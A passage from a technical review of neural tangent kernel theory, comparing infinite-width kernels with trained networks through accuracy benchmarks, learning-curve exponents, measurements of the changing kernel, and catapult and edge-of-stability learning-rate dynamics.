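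The squared loss also lowered the accuracy of the fully connected networks. With cross-entropy, which practitioners normally use for classification, the best fully connected network reached 58.99%, compared with 58.61% for the NNGP. The kernels' lead over single fully connected networks therefore depends on the choice of loss.

Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, changes the result more. With augmentation and the squared loss, the best fully connected network reached 69.4% and the best kernel 62.4%. For convolutional models, the network and kernel figures were 85.6% and 73.2% with flattening, and 86.7% and 84.8% with pooling. Cross-entropy raised the best convolutional networks to 88.8% with flattening and 88.3% with pooling. The networks could learn from all the augmented images together, but the size of the kernel matrix grows with the square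 of the number of images. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues therefore fitted a separate kernel model to each of 32 or 50 augmented training sets and averaged the predictions. Some of the gap may come from this approximation.

The kernels also gained a lot from ZCA whitening, a linear transformation of the inputs that reduces the correlations between pixels without using the labels. A regularised version raised the pooled NNGP's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.5%, a gain more than twice the NNGP's deficit against the baseline network. An accuracy gap is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned from the labels, because better similarities between raw inputs can close much of it. Whitening also helped the pooled networks, which stayed slightly ahead.

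Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues list a kernel from Shankar and colleagues (2020) that reached 89.8% accuracy, higher than any other kernel they list and any of their own finite networks. However, Shankar and colleagues had tuned the kernel on the test set, and it has no corresponding finite network to compare it with.

The amount of computation kernels require also limited these experiments. Computing one pooled kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU-hours. It also required double precision, because even with only about 10,000 images, rounding errors in single precision can overwhelm the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Adlam and colleagues (2023) have since extended regression with neural kernels to millions of examples.

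### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

When a kernel matches a network's accuracy, one possible reason is that gradient descent does roughly what Bayesian inference does. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing whole sets of predictions instead of accuracies. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches of examples.)

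They used tasks with two classes and defined a function as a list of predicted labels for the test set. With 100 test images, for example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists. They then compared two probabilities for each function:

- the probability that a network trained from a random start ends up at this function
- the Bayesian posterior probability, meaning the probability that a network with random weights computes this function, given that it classifies every training example correctly.

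To estimate the first probability, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, stopping each one once it fitted all the training examples, and counted how often each function appeared. They used the NNGP to estimate the second, because almost no randomly drawn networks would fit the training set.

The two probabilities were strongly correlated for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, film reviews and radar data. This held for several variants of gradient descent, including Adam. The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the few functions with high probability made few errors on the test set. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise well mainly because random weights favour simple functions, and that the choice of optimiser has only a second-order effect. For example,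 changing the batch size altered the probabilities slightly, and changing the learning rate could compensate.

This correlation is stronger evidence than a match in accuracy, because it depends on which images each method gets wrong. But any two good classifiers would show some correlation. If one test image is ambiguous and the rest are clear, both methods will divide most of their probability between the same two functions.

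Mingard and colleagues also chose wide layers to make the NNGP a good approximation. Theory already predicts some agreement for such networks, because last-layer training samples exactly from the posterior at infinite width and full training only replaces one fixed kernel with another. Their experiments extend this to practical optimisers but don't test networks far from the limit. Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who found larger differences between trained networks and finite Bayesian ones when they used Monte Carlo sampling instead of the NNGP.

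Critics in the online dispute over feature learning objected that networks sampled from the infinite-width posterior would have no better features to transfer to a new task. Agreement on the outputs for one task doesn't refute this objection, because networks with very different hidden layers can give the same outputs.

Defenders of the sampling picture replied that feature learning lets a network be small but doesn't make it generalise better. In their view, a narrow network has to learn features because its random hidden layers can't express the required function. For example, the layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, are at least a hundred times narrower than its input of about 200,000 numbers.

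A direct test would draw random weights for a narrow network until it fit the training data, then compare it with one trained by gradient descent, but this is impossible at realistic sizes. The yacht experiment is a small step toward such a test. In it, the finite Bayesian network predicted better than the infinite one, which suggests a finite network's features can improve its predictions even without gradient descent.

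### The optimiser explanation

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that infinite-width kernels do badly at least partly because they imitate plain gradient descent, while practitioners use better optimisers such as Adam.

Sernau's paper first argues that an infinitely wide network doesn't need to learn features, because its frozen hidden layer already contains units with every possible setting of their weights. Moving some units towards a useful setting has the same effect on the output as increasing the output weights of the units already at that setting. The paper proves that for any change to the hidden units, some change to the output weights produces the same function.

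However, this proves only that suitable output weights exist. Sernau adds that gradient descent on the output weights can also reduce the loss whenever a change to the hidden units could. But many functions fit the training data, and training the output weights can lead to a different one than training the hidden units. In the earlier example with an irrelevant second coordinate, an infinite layer would contain plenty of units that ignore that coordinate, but kernel regression still wouldn't single them out.

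Sernau trained a six-layer transformer language model for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Each layer contains a small fully connected network, and Sernau compared four versions of it: an ordinary one, one with its first weight matrix frozen, a finite-width kernel version that follows plain gradient descent, and a kernel version that follows a modified form of Adam. The gradient-descent kernel version had a higher loss than the frozen network, although neither could learn features in those layers. The Adam kernel version closely tracked the frozen network at many widths.

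This shows that the optimiser can cause part of a performance gap. But the frozen network is not the one people use. Sernau predicts that the Adam version would also match the ordinary network at infinite width, but leaves testing this to future work.

The choice of optimiser also can't explain the gaps in fully fitted regression. In Sernau's construction, a single kernel model's output is a weighted sum of kernel values, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), whether it is trained with plain gradient descent or the modified Adam. If the model fits every training label exactly and the kernel matrix is invertible, the coefficients must be a = K(X, X)⁻¹y. Both optimisers therefore reach the same predictions, and a better one only reaches them sooner. That speed matters for a language model, which stops training long before it fits all its data.

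Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues computed their infinite-width predictions by solving the regression equations without an optimiser, and trained the baseline networks with plain gradient descent on small batches. The networks with pooling still beat the kernels with pooling. Slow optimisation did hurt the linearised network with pooling, which reached about 70% test accuracy, seven percentage points below the exact NTK solution.

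## Learning curves and direct measurements of the changing kernel

Test accuracy at one dataset size depends on preprocessing, tuning and the choice of loss, and in the CIFAR-10 comparisons these choices could reverse the ranking of a network and its kernel. A learning curve, which plots test error against the number of training examples, is harder to distort. It is also more relevant to feature learning, because a network that learns from the labels which differences between inputs matter should gain more from each further batch of data than a kernel that can't.

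### Why the slope matters

For many networks, test error falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples m:

error ≈ A m^(−β).

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The exponent β is its steepness, and the constant A shifts it up or down. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that hyperparameters affect the exponent less than they affect the error at any one size.

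Two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, so a comparison at one training-set size can favor either method. Suppose a kernel has 12% error with 500 examples and a network has 15%, and their errors fall with exponents of 0.213 and 0.307. The two errors are equal at about 5,400 examples, and the network has lower error beyond that.

Power laws like this one are among the most reliable regularities in deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the simple empirical laws that point towards such a theory, and lists predicting them as an open problem. A kernel theory that gets the exponent wrong therefore fails to explain a basic regularity, which is a more fundamental failure than being a few points off in accuracy.

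### A matched comparison

Vyas and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to its infinite-width NTK and its empirical NTK. The empirical NTK is the kernel computed from the finite network's actual weights, here at initialisation. Earlier work by Paccolat and colleagues and by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had found that networks have steeper learning curves than their empirical NTKs. But an empirical NTK is a noisy version of the infinite-width one, so the infinite-width NTK's learning curve might still have been as steep as the network's.

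Vyas and colleagues trained all three models to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a set of images that a generative model produced to resemble CIFAR-10. CIFAR-5m has far more examples than CIFAR-10. All three models used the NTK parameterization, the squared loss, and the same version of stochastic gradient descent, with the same batch size and a shared learning rate below the critical rate. The three models therefore have the same limit as the width grows, and any difference between them comes from finite width.

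They stopped each model at its best test error and fitted an exponent to each curve. The last two columns below show what the exponents imply if the error follows a pure power law.

| Model | Exponent | Error after 100 times more data | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 24% of the original | 10 times |
| Infinite NTK | 0.213 | 37% of the original | 26 times |
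| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 43% of the original | 42 times |

If all three started at 10% error, 100 times more data would reduce the error to 2.4% for the network, 3.7% for the infinite NTK and 4.3% for the empirical NTK.

These figures are somewhat too optimistic, because Vyas and colleagues actually fitted the formula A(1/m + α)^β. The constant α allows for a minimum error for a given architecture, and the curve flattens near that minimum. Their network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 examples to 4.1% with 64,000, a factor of 3.7 for 128 times more data. A pure power law with exponent 0.307 would give a factor of 4.4. The exponents still rank the three models, but extrapolating them far beyond the measured sizes would be risky.

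Slow optimisation, which spoiled some earlier comparisons, doesn't seem to explain the gap. Solving the kernel equations directly, with the best amount of regularisation, gave worse test error than training the kernels by gradient descent. A second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number was odd or even, gave similar exponents: 0.28 for a network, 0.22 for its infinite NTK and 0.19 for its empirical NTK. Unlike on dogs and horses, the network was ahead even with small training sets.

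Both tasks have two classes and small images, because kernels for anything larger took too much computation. Vyas and colleagues claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings, not that every dataset and architecture has one.

### Width and learning rate

The theorems guarantee that the gap closes at infinite width, so a wide enough network should lose its advantage. Vyas and colleagues looked for this by fixing the training set at 4,000 images and widening the network from 16 to 1,024 channels. The empirical NTK's error fell steadily towards that of the infinite NTK. The network's error fell at first, then rose towards the same value.

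The decline was clearer on the house-number task because using 1,000 training examples made it feasible to train networks with 4,096 channels. In these experiments, networks of intermediate width did best, and very wide networks did worse because they behaved more like their kernels. This contradicts the common belief that once a network is big enough to fit its training data, making it bigger can only help.

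Networks of the widths people use are still far from the limit, though. The table shows the network's exponent on the dogs and horses after various changes to the original setup. The infinite NTK's exponent was 0.213, or 0.219 when trained to convergence.

| Change | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| 16 channels | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
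| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| 512 channels, trained to convergence | 0.292 |

Only lowering the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 removed the advantage. This is surprising because the original rate was already below the critical rate. The randomness of small batches doesn't explain the advantage, since using all the examples in every step hardly changed the exponent.

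The evidence that finite width has no effect without large steps is limited. Vyas and colleagues could repeat the slow training at only one width, and they couldn't tell whether even their lowest learning rates had reached the limit of infinitely small steps. They did reach that limit on an artificial task in which only two of the 30 input coordinates determined the label. The network still outperformed both kernels on that task, and larger steps improved it further.

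### Measuring how far a kernel has moved

A steeper learning curve is indirect evidence that the kernel has changed. To measure the change directly, researchers compute the empirical NTK at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

One way to compare two checkpoints is the kernel distance, which Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. Write the two kernel matrices as long lists of numbers, and take one minus the cosine of the angle between the lists:

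distance = 1 − Σ Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) Θ'(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (‖Θ‖ ‖Θ'‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Doubling every entry leaves the distance at zero, so it ignores changes that merely speed up learning. In the earlier three-layer example, the NTK gave two inputs at right angles a similarity of 0.265, on a scale where each input has similarity 1 with itself. If training raised 0.265 to 1, the kernel distance would be 0.14.

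A small kernel distance is poor evidence that nothing important has changed, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the distance and it doesn't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. In the MNIST kernel that Jacot and colleagues measured, the first eigenvalue was about 42 times the second. If training replaced that kernel's second eigenvector with an entirely new pattern, the distance would be only about 0.0006.

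The other approach is to test how well a model performs with the changed kernel. Researchers train the network normally for some time, freeze its kernel, and from then on train a linear model with the frozen kernel. If this model has a lower test error than a linear model that uses the initial kernel, that suggests early training improved the kernel. But this conclusion depends on a detail of the experiment's design, which matters for the disagreement below.

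### The first few epochs

Fort and colleagues took both kinds of measurement on standard image classifiers, mainly ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used practical settings, such as a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, rather than ones chosen to suit the theory.

The kernel's velocity, meaning the kernel distance covered per epoch (one pass through the training data), fell steeply during the first few epochs, then settled at a low but nonzero value. Practitioners often reduce the learning rate partway through training, which could slow the kernel by itself, so Fort and colleagues also trained with a constant rate and found the same pattern.

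The frozen-kernel test showed that the kernel's early changes were useful. A network linearised after three or four epochs of ordinary training reached a test error at least three times lower than one linearised at initialisation. A network linearised after 30 to 90 epochs roughly matched the error of one trained normally for all 200.

Fort and colleagues made two copies of a network at different points in training, trained the copies on differently shuffled data, and measured the error along the straight line between their final weights. The error rose sharply along this line when they made the copies at the very beginning, but hardly at all when they made them after two or three epochs. By then the weights had apparently settled into one region of low loss. The kernel's velocity levelled off at about the same time, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish that either event causes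 the other.

They also tried to separate the effects of linearisation and small steps. From each checkpoint, they trained the full network at a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest at which it would converge in reasonable time, and compared it with the linearised network. The full network did clearly better from checkpoints in the first few epochs, but the difference disappeared for later checkpoints. At this width, the fixed-kernel approximation therefore fails early in training even for small steps. Later in training, it describes small steps well but remains poor for the larger steps used in practice.

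### Does the kernel settle down?

Others had interpreted such results as a phase transition, in which the kernel changes quickly for a few epochs and then changes little. If so, most of training would be ordinary kernel regression with a kernel learned early on, which would make the theory simpler.

Vyas and colleagues disagree. They extracted the empirical NTK from their dogs-and-horses network at many points in training and fitted each kernel to all 64,000 training images. For about the first 140 steps, less than half an epoch, the kernel hardly changed, and the network's test error followed that of a model using the initial kernel. The extracted kernel then improved at a constant rate on logarithmic axes, with no slowdown before the network had fitted 95% of its training images.

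Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of axes. If a kernel's error fell from 40% after one epoch to 20% after four, 10% after 16 and 5% after 64, the curve would be a straight line on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, it would look like a fast phase followed by a slow one, because the error would fall by an average of 6.7 percentage points per epoch at first, then by 0.8, then by 0.1. For this reason, Vyas and colleagues consider their results compatible with the earlier measurements.

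But the designs differ in other ways too:

- Fort and colleagues linearised the network around its current weights and kept its current outputs, so their linear model inherited everything the network had already learned. Vyas and colleagues dropped the outputs and fitted the labels from zero, so only the kernel could carry anything over.
- Fort and colleagues measured the kernel's movement as well as its usefulness. A kernel can move a long way without getting better, or improve a great deal by moving slightly in the right direction.
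- The learning rates were practical in one study and below the critical rate in the other, and ordinary training lasted up to 200 epochs in one while the time measurements in the other covered 32.

The first difference makes the earlier study's most quoted number, the factor of three, weaker evidence about the kernel. A network trained for four epochs is already a decent classifier, so a linear model that starts from its outputs would have a fairly low error even with a useless kernel. The factor of three therefore reflects both the kernel and the inherited outputs. The later design isolates the kernel's effect better and still shows a large improvement.

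The straight line counts against treating the kernel as finished after a few epochs. Both studies found that the kernel was still improving well after that. The line doesn't refute the drop in kernel velocity, which is a different quantity.

### The kernel at the end of training

The empirical NTK of a fully trained network is called the after-kernel, a term from Philip Long's 2021 work. Vyas and colleagues trained networks, then fitted each network's after-kernel from scratch to the same examples. They confirmed earlier findings that the fitted kernel has almost the same test error as the network, across the range of dataset sizes. Fitting the kernel to fresh examples instead made little difference, so the kernel hadn't just memorised the network's training images.

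This result gives the kernel theory strong support. Kernel regression can account for the trained network's accuracy if it uses the right kernel, but the only known way to get that kernel is to train the network first.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether a moderate amount of data is enough to learn the kernel before switching to ordinary kernel regression. They took after-kernels from networks trained on different numbers of images, up to about a million, and fitted each kernel to just 500 examples. The error kept falling as the networks' training sets grew, so the kernel was still improving at about a million images, even though the task was simply to tell dogs from horses.

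They also measured learning curves for after-kernels trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images and then held fixed. The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, far below the network's 0.307 and below even the initial kernel's 0.185. The kernel trained on 64,000 images had the lower error of the two despite its slightly lower exponent, because a kernel that is already good after a few examples has less to gain from more. Exponents are therefore a much less fair test between models with different head starts than between models that start from nothing. The comparison still shows that no kernel frozen partway reproduces the network's curve.

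Some theories allow the kernel to change but assume that the second derivatives of the output stay fixed. In effect, they replace the network with a quadratic function of its weights instead of a linear one. Vyas and colleagues tried this quadratic model, built from the initial weights, and its learning curve was also worse than the network's. Fort and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding the quadratic terms lowered the error, but useful learning still began only at about the same point in training.

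### Fine-tuning, where linearisation does better

If a learned kernel works well and a random one doesn't, linearisation should work best when training starts from an already trained network. People do this when they fine-tune a large pretrained model, often with only a few dozen examples.

Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, extended the NTK to the Adam optimiser and tested the idea on 14 language tasks. They found that fine-tuning often behaved like regression with the pretrained model's kernel if they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. For example, the model might read a film review followed by "It was" and have to add "great" or "terrible". A plausible reason is that pretraining consisted of filling in missing words, so the model needs only a small adjustment for the new task.

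These results show that a short final stage of training can be lazy. They are sometimes used to argue that real networks are lazy in general, but the kernel in these experiments comes from a very long pretraining run, and the infinite-width formulas for random networks don't predict it. The results on fixed after-kernels also suggest that linearised fine-tuning would fall behind ordinary fine-tuning as the new task's dataset grows, although those results come from small image classifiers and may not carry over.

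### Reading features from the kernel

If training stores what it learns in the kernel, inspecting the kernel might show what the network has learned. But theorists and interpretability researchers mean different things by "feature". According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that correspond to concepts a human would recognise, without a precise definition. Theorists say that a network learns features when its NTK changes, which is precise but "offers limited interpretability".

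Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, conjectured that the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the largest eigenvalues line up with the concepts a trained network uses. An eigenvector assigns one number to each input in a dataset, and a human concept can do the same, for example 1 if a sentence contains a verb and 0 if it doesn't. A related idea, which the LessWrong post *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* calls the empirical NTK hypothesis, is that the kernel at the end of training can approximate the function the network has learned. The after-kernel experiments support that hypothesis for two image tasks, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

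The first test used a network that Lin trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Such networks show grokking, meaning they fit the training examples early but only much later, and quite suddenly, start getting new ones right. Earlier work had already established how this network does the addition. Its first layer computes waves in a and in b, such as cos(2πka/29) for k from 1 to 14, and its second layer combines them into waves in the sum a + b and the difference a − b.

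The trained kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, separated from the rest by sharp drops. Lin scored how fully each group's eigenvectors contained a family of waves, with 28 meaning the whole family. The first group scored 27.5 for the waves in a, and matched the waves in b as well. The second scored 26.5 for the waves in the sum. Random directions scored about 1.8.

The first match was there before training, so it is less impressive than it looks. Lin attributes it to the structure of the kernel. Each input is a list that marks which number a is and which number b is, so the inner product of two inputs counts how many of the two numbers they share. The kernel of a wide random network depends only on this count. By symmetry, such a kernel must have a group of 56 equal eigenvalues whose eigenvectors are each the sum of a mean-zero function of a and a mean-zero function of b. The 28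 waves in a span every mean-zero function of a, so a perfect match is unavoidable, and any other basis for these functions would match equally well.

The second match is the real evidence, because symmetry alone doesn't favour a + b over any other combination of the two numbers. The overlap with the waves in the sum was small at initialisation and rose during training, fastest at about the time the network began to get new examples right. The kernel had come to treat pairs with the same sum as similar, as a kernel must to generalise on this task.

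A small transformer gave a stricter test, because transformers solve the problem with only a few of the 14 frequencies. Which ones they use depends on the random starting weights and can't be predicted from the symmetry of the inputs. In the run that Lin describes in detail, the transformer used k = 1 and k = 12. The five leading eigenvectors of the kernels for individual layers matched waves at those two frequencies, scoring about 3.9 out of 4, compared with roughly 0.15 for random directions.

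Language models are harder, partly because the calculation is so large. For a model with 100 million parameters, 1,000 inputs and 100 possible outputs, just storing the slopes would take 40,000 gigabytes. Lin avoided this with a method that approximates the leading eigenvectors without storing the matrix, and applied it to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, reading simple children's stories. The eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the same number of principal components of the model's activations did. This result is encouraging but much weaker than the one for addition, because nobody has a full list of the features a language model uses, and beating one standard baseline at finding grammar doesn't show that the eigenvectors are the model's own features.

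On 25 November 2026, Lin (2026) announced in *Progress Report* that the project was deprioritising the approach. The update describes an attempt to explain the addition results theoretically, using mean-field methods from physics. Lin had hoped to find out whether, in other settings, a gap also opens in the kernel's eigenvalues once the network has learned its features, and whether the eigenvectors also rotate towards those features during training. Both would matter in practice. A gap would indicate how many eigenvectors to examine in a model whose features are not already known.

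## Experiments on the size of the learning rate

Vyas and colleagues found that their convolutional network lost its advantage over its kernel only when the learning rate was extremely small. Theorems that assume an infinitely small learning rate therefore omit the effect of the learning rate's size.

### The critical learning rate

Take a linearised network with the squared loss, and let e be the column of its errors f − y on the training examples. One step of gradient descent changes them to

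new e = (I − ηΘ) e.

Along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue λ₀ gives the strictest condition, so the linearised model diverges when η exceeds the critical learning rate 2/λ₀. In the one-weight model f(x) = wx with x = 2, the kernel is 4 and the critical rate is 0.5. At that rate, the error kept alternating between −4 and 4.

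One large eigenvalue can slow learning in every other direction. The MNIST kernel that Jacot and colleagues measured has a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, which gives a critical learning rate of about 44. Even at that rate, each step reduces the error along the third eigenvector by only 3.4%, so people who want to train quickly have a good reason to try larger steps.

The eigenvalue λ₀ also measures how sharply the loss curves. For a linear model with the squared loss, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Θ and is the same at all values of the weights. A linear model that starts to diverge therefore can't move to a flatter region. In a real network the curvature depends on the weights, so a network that starts to diverge might move to a region where the loss is flatter.

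### A solvable network above the critical rate

In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) worked out exactly what happens in the one-hidden-layer linear network used earlier to show why the kernel stops moving. If the hidden weights are u and the output weights are v, the output at x = 1 is f = v·u/√n and the kernel is λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n. The only training example is now x = 1 with label 0, so the loss is f²/2.

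One step of gradient descent gives

new u = u − (ηf/√n) v and new v = v − (ηf/√n) u.

Taking the inner product of the new vectors and dividing by √n gives the new output. Adding their squared lengths and dividing by n gives the new kernel:

new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f,

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

Both equations are exact. For large n, the learning rate puts training in one of three phases:

- In the lazy phase, η is below 2/λ₀. The output shrinks towards its label of 0 and the kernel changes only by order 1/n, as the fixed-kernel theorems predict.
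- In the catapult phase, η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. The output grows at first, but ηλ − 4 is negative, so every step lowers λ. Once λ is below 2/η, the output can shrink to 0.
- In the divergent phase, η is above 4/λ₀. Now ηλ − 4 is positive, so λ grows along with the output and training fails.

Suppose n = 1,000, f = 1 and λ = 2, so the boundaries are at η = 1 and η = 2. The table shows the network at η = 1.5 alongside the fixed-kernel model.

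| Step | f, network | λ, network | f, fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 1.999 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 1.993 | 4 |
| 3 | −7.76 | 1.969 | −8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 1.874 | 16 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 1.519 | −32 |
| 6 | 8.59 | 0.565 | 64 |
| 7 | 2.74 | 0.215 | −128 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.174 | 256 |

The two models are hard to tell apart for the first few steps. By step 5 the network's loss is about 370 times its initial value. The output then starts to shrink, even though λ is still above 2/η = 1.333, because the term η²f²/n has grown to 0.83. This term shrinks along with f, so the network can converge only if λ also falls below 1.333, which happens at step 6. The value of λ eventually settles near 0.12, while the fixed-kernel model keeps diverging.

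The curvature λ falls because the steps overshoot. With c = ηf/√n, a step multiplies the vector u + v by 1 − c and the vector u − v by 1 + c. Each overshoot flips the sign of the output f, and therefore of c. Two steps with c and −c would multiply both vectors by 1 − c², making both shorter. This would reduce λ, which is proportional to the sum of their squared lengths.

The label has almost no effect on how the kernel changes during a catapult. In the version with many examples, the error grows fastest along the kernel's top eigenvector, and the outputs soon become much larger than the labels, so which similarities change depends mostly on the initial kernel. The catapult refutes the prediction that the kernel stays fixed, but a network could go through one without learning anything about which differences between inputs matter for the task.

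### Why a wider network doesn't prevent it

Catapults still occur in wide networks, even though the kernel's change at each step has a factor 1/n. The change is also proportional to f², and f grows exponentially, so f²/n becomes of order one once f reaches about √n. If f doubles at each step, this takes about 5 steps for n = 1,000, 10 steps for a million and 15 for a billion.

Writing g = f/√n makes this clearer, because n then drops out of both equations:

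new g = (1 − ηλ + η²g²) g and new λ = λ + ηg²(ηλ − 4).

The width now affects only the starting value of g, which is 0.03 for n = 1,000 and 0.001 for n = 1,000,000. A wider network starts with a smaller g and takes a few more steps to reach the same kind of catapult.

The usual theorems hold the number of steps fixed as the width n goes to infinity. The output f doesn't reach order √n in a fixed number of steps, so above the critical learning rate the limiting network diverges. If the number of steps instead grows like log n, the kernel still drops at infinite width. Adding corrections in powers of 1/n to the fixed-kernel solution can't capture this drop, because all the corrections become equally large once f is of order √n.

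### Tests on real networks

No one has proved that the three phases occur in deep nonlinear networks, so Lewkowycz and colleagues tested them as predictions. They trained wide networks with the squared loss and SGD without momentum, and computed λ₀ from the empirical NTK. The critical rate was 6.25 for a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST, and 0.18 for a Wide ResNet (a residual network with many channels) on CIFAR-10.

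The lower boundary matched the model's prediction. At learning rates below 2/λ₀, the kernel's largest eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, it fell below 2/η, and the loss rose for fewer than ten steps before falling. However, ReLU networks could train at rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the predicted maximum. This multiple depended strongly on the activation function but only weakly on the rest of the architecture. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU provides another way to reduce the curvature.

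Networks usually reached their best accuracy in the catapult phase. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 MNIST digits, was most accurate at a learning rate close to 12/λ₀. So were a convolutional network and the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, when every learning rate was tested for the same number of steps. But this comparison favours large learning rates, because a network's weights may hardly have changed after 12,000 tiny steps.

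A fairer comparison gives every network the same total η × steps. The Wide ResNet still did best above the critical rate. For the convolutional network, once the final learning rates were also equal, accuracy was about the same at every initial rate up to the maximum and was unrelated to the curvature. Large steps therefore don't always improve accuracy, and a flatter minimum doesn't reliably indicate that accuracy has improved.

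The solvable model also predicts that the kernel becomes constant again after the catapult. To check this, Lewkowycz and colleagues linearised the small MNIST network after 10 steps. The linear model matched the real network's accuracy at learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, whereas a network linearised at step 0 can't train above 2/λ₀. At least on this small task, a short catapult followed by ordinary kernel regression accounts for the network's accuracy.

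### The edge of stability

A catapult happens when the curvature is too high for the learning rate from the start. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the curvature usually climbs to the threshold even if it starts far below. They tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is usually close to the largest eigenvalue of the NTK for the squared loss.

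The main example is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using all the images in every step. With very small steps, the sharpness rose for almost all of training. At η = 0.01, it rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

On a quadratic loss, these swings would have grown forever. Here, the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. Cohen and colleagues call this the edge of stability. When they reduced the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, so the larger steps had kept it from rising.

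The same pattern appeared in many fully connected and convolutional networks, and in a transformer trained on text. In a simulation of training with infinitely small steps, the sharpness of a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to 2,228. To keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout training, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas it finished in 329 steps at a rate of 0.16.

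A fixed kernel could not produce a 350-fold increase in curvature. The increase happened with infinitely small steps, so large steps can't have caused it. At practical widths the kernel changes a great deal even without large steps, and large steps limit how big its top eigenvalue can get. The sharpness rose less in wider networks, as expected if they are closer to the fixed-kernel limit.

The VGG also shows that sharpness can rise to the stability threshold during training even when the learning rate is below the critical rate at initialisation. The network's initial sharpness of 6.3 gives a critical rate of about 0.32. At half that rate, 0.16, the threshold is a sharpness of 12.5, which the network reaches and would far exceed with smaller steps. This may be part of why Vyas and colleagues had to go so far below the critical rate before their network behaved like its kernel.

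The swings stop growing because they reduce the curvature that causes them. Consider the loss ½ba², where a is the position along a steep direction and b is the curvature there, which also depends on the weights. The slope with respect to b is ½a², so each step lowers b by ½ηa². Wider swings in a make the curvature fall faster, until the swings die down and the curvature can rise again. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) developed this idea into a theory of "self-stabilization". Cohen and colleagues had already suggested that training at the edge might be an endless series of tiny catapults.

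It is harder to explain why training ends so close to the threshold, since many simpler models end well below it. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function on which gradient descent does end with a sharpness just under 2/η, and proved why this happens for a large region of starting points. Theorists were still working on the general case in 2026, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*.

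### Step size, gradient noise and weight decay

In ordinary training, a larger learning rate also amplifies the noise from small batches, which many people had credited with steering networks to flat minima. The solvable model, the runs at the edge of stability and the 512-digit MNIST experiment have no such noise, because they use every example in every step. Large steps still gave the best accuracy in the MNIST experiment. When Vyas and colleagues switched to full batches, their network's learning curve was nearly as steep as before.

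However, noise also affects the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that smaller batches lower it, and that under SGD it doesn't settle at 2/η or any other value they could predict. The common version of momentum, with parameter β, raises the threshold from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η for β = 0.9.

Weight decay is harder to separate from step size. In plain SGD, each step of weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to η, so the total shrinkage depends on η × steps. Both CIFAR-10 networks in the catapult study had weight decay, so in the comparison with equal numbers of steps, it shrank the weights more in the networks with large learning rates. The comparison with equal η × steps roughly removes this difference, and in that comparison only the Wide ResNet still benefited from large steps. Neither comparison tested large steps without weight decay, which matters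 because Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues had found that the two together can help far more than either alone.

### Unstable outputs or frozen features

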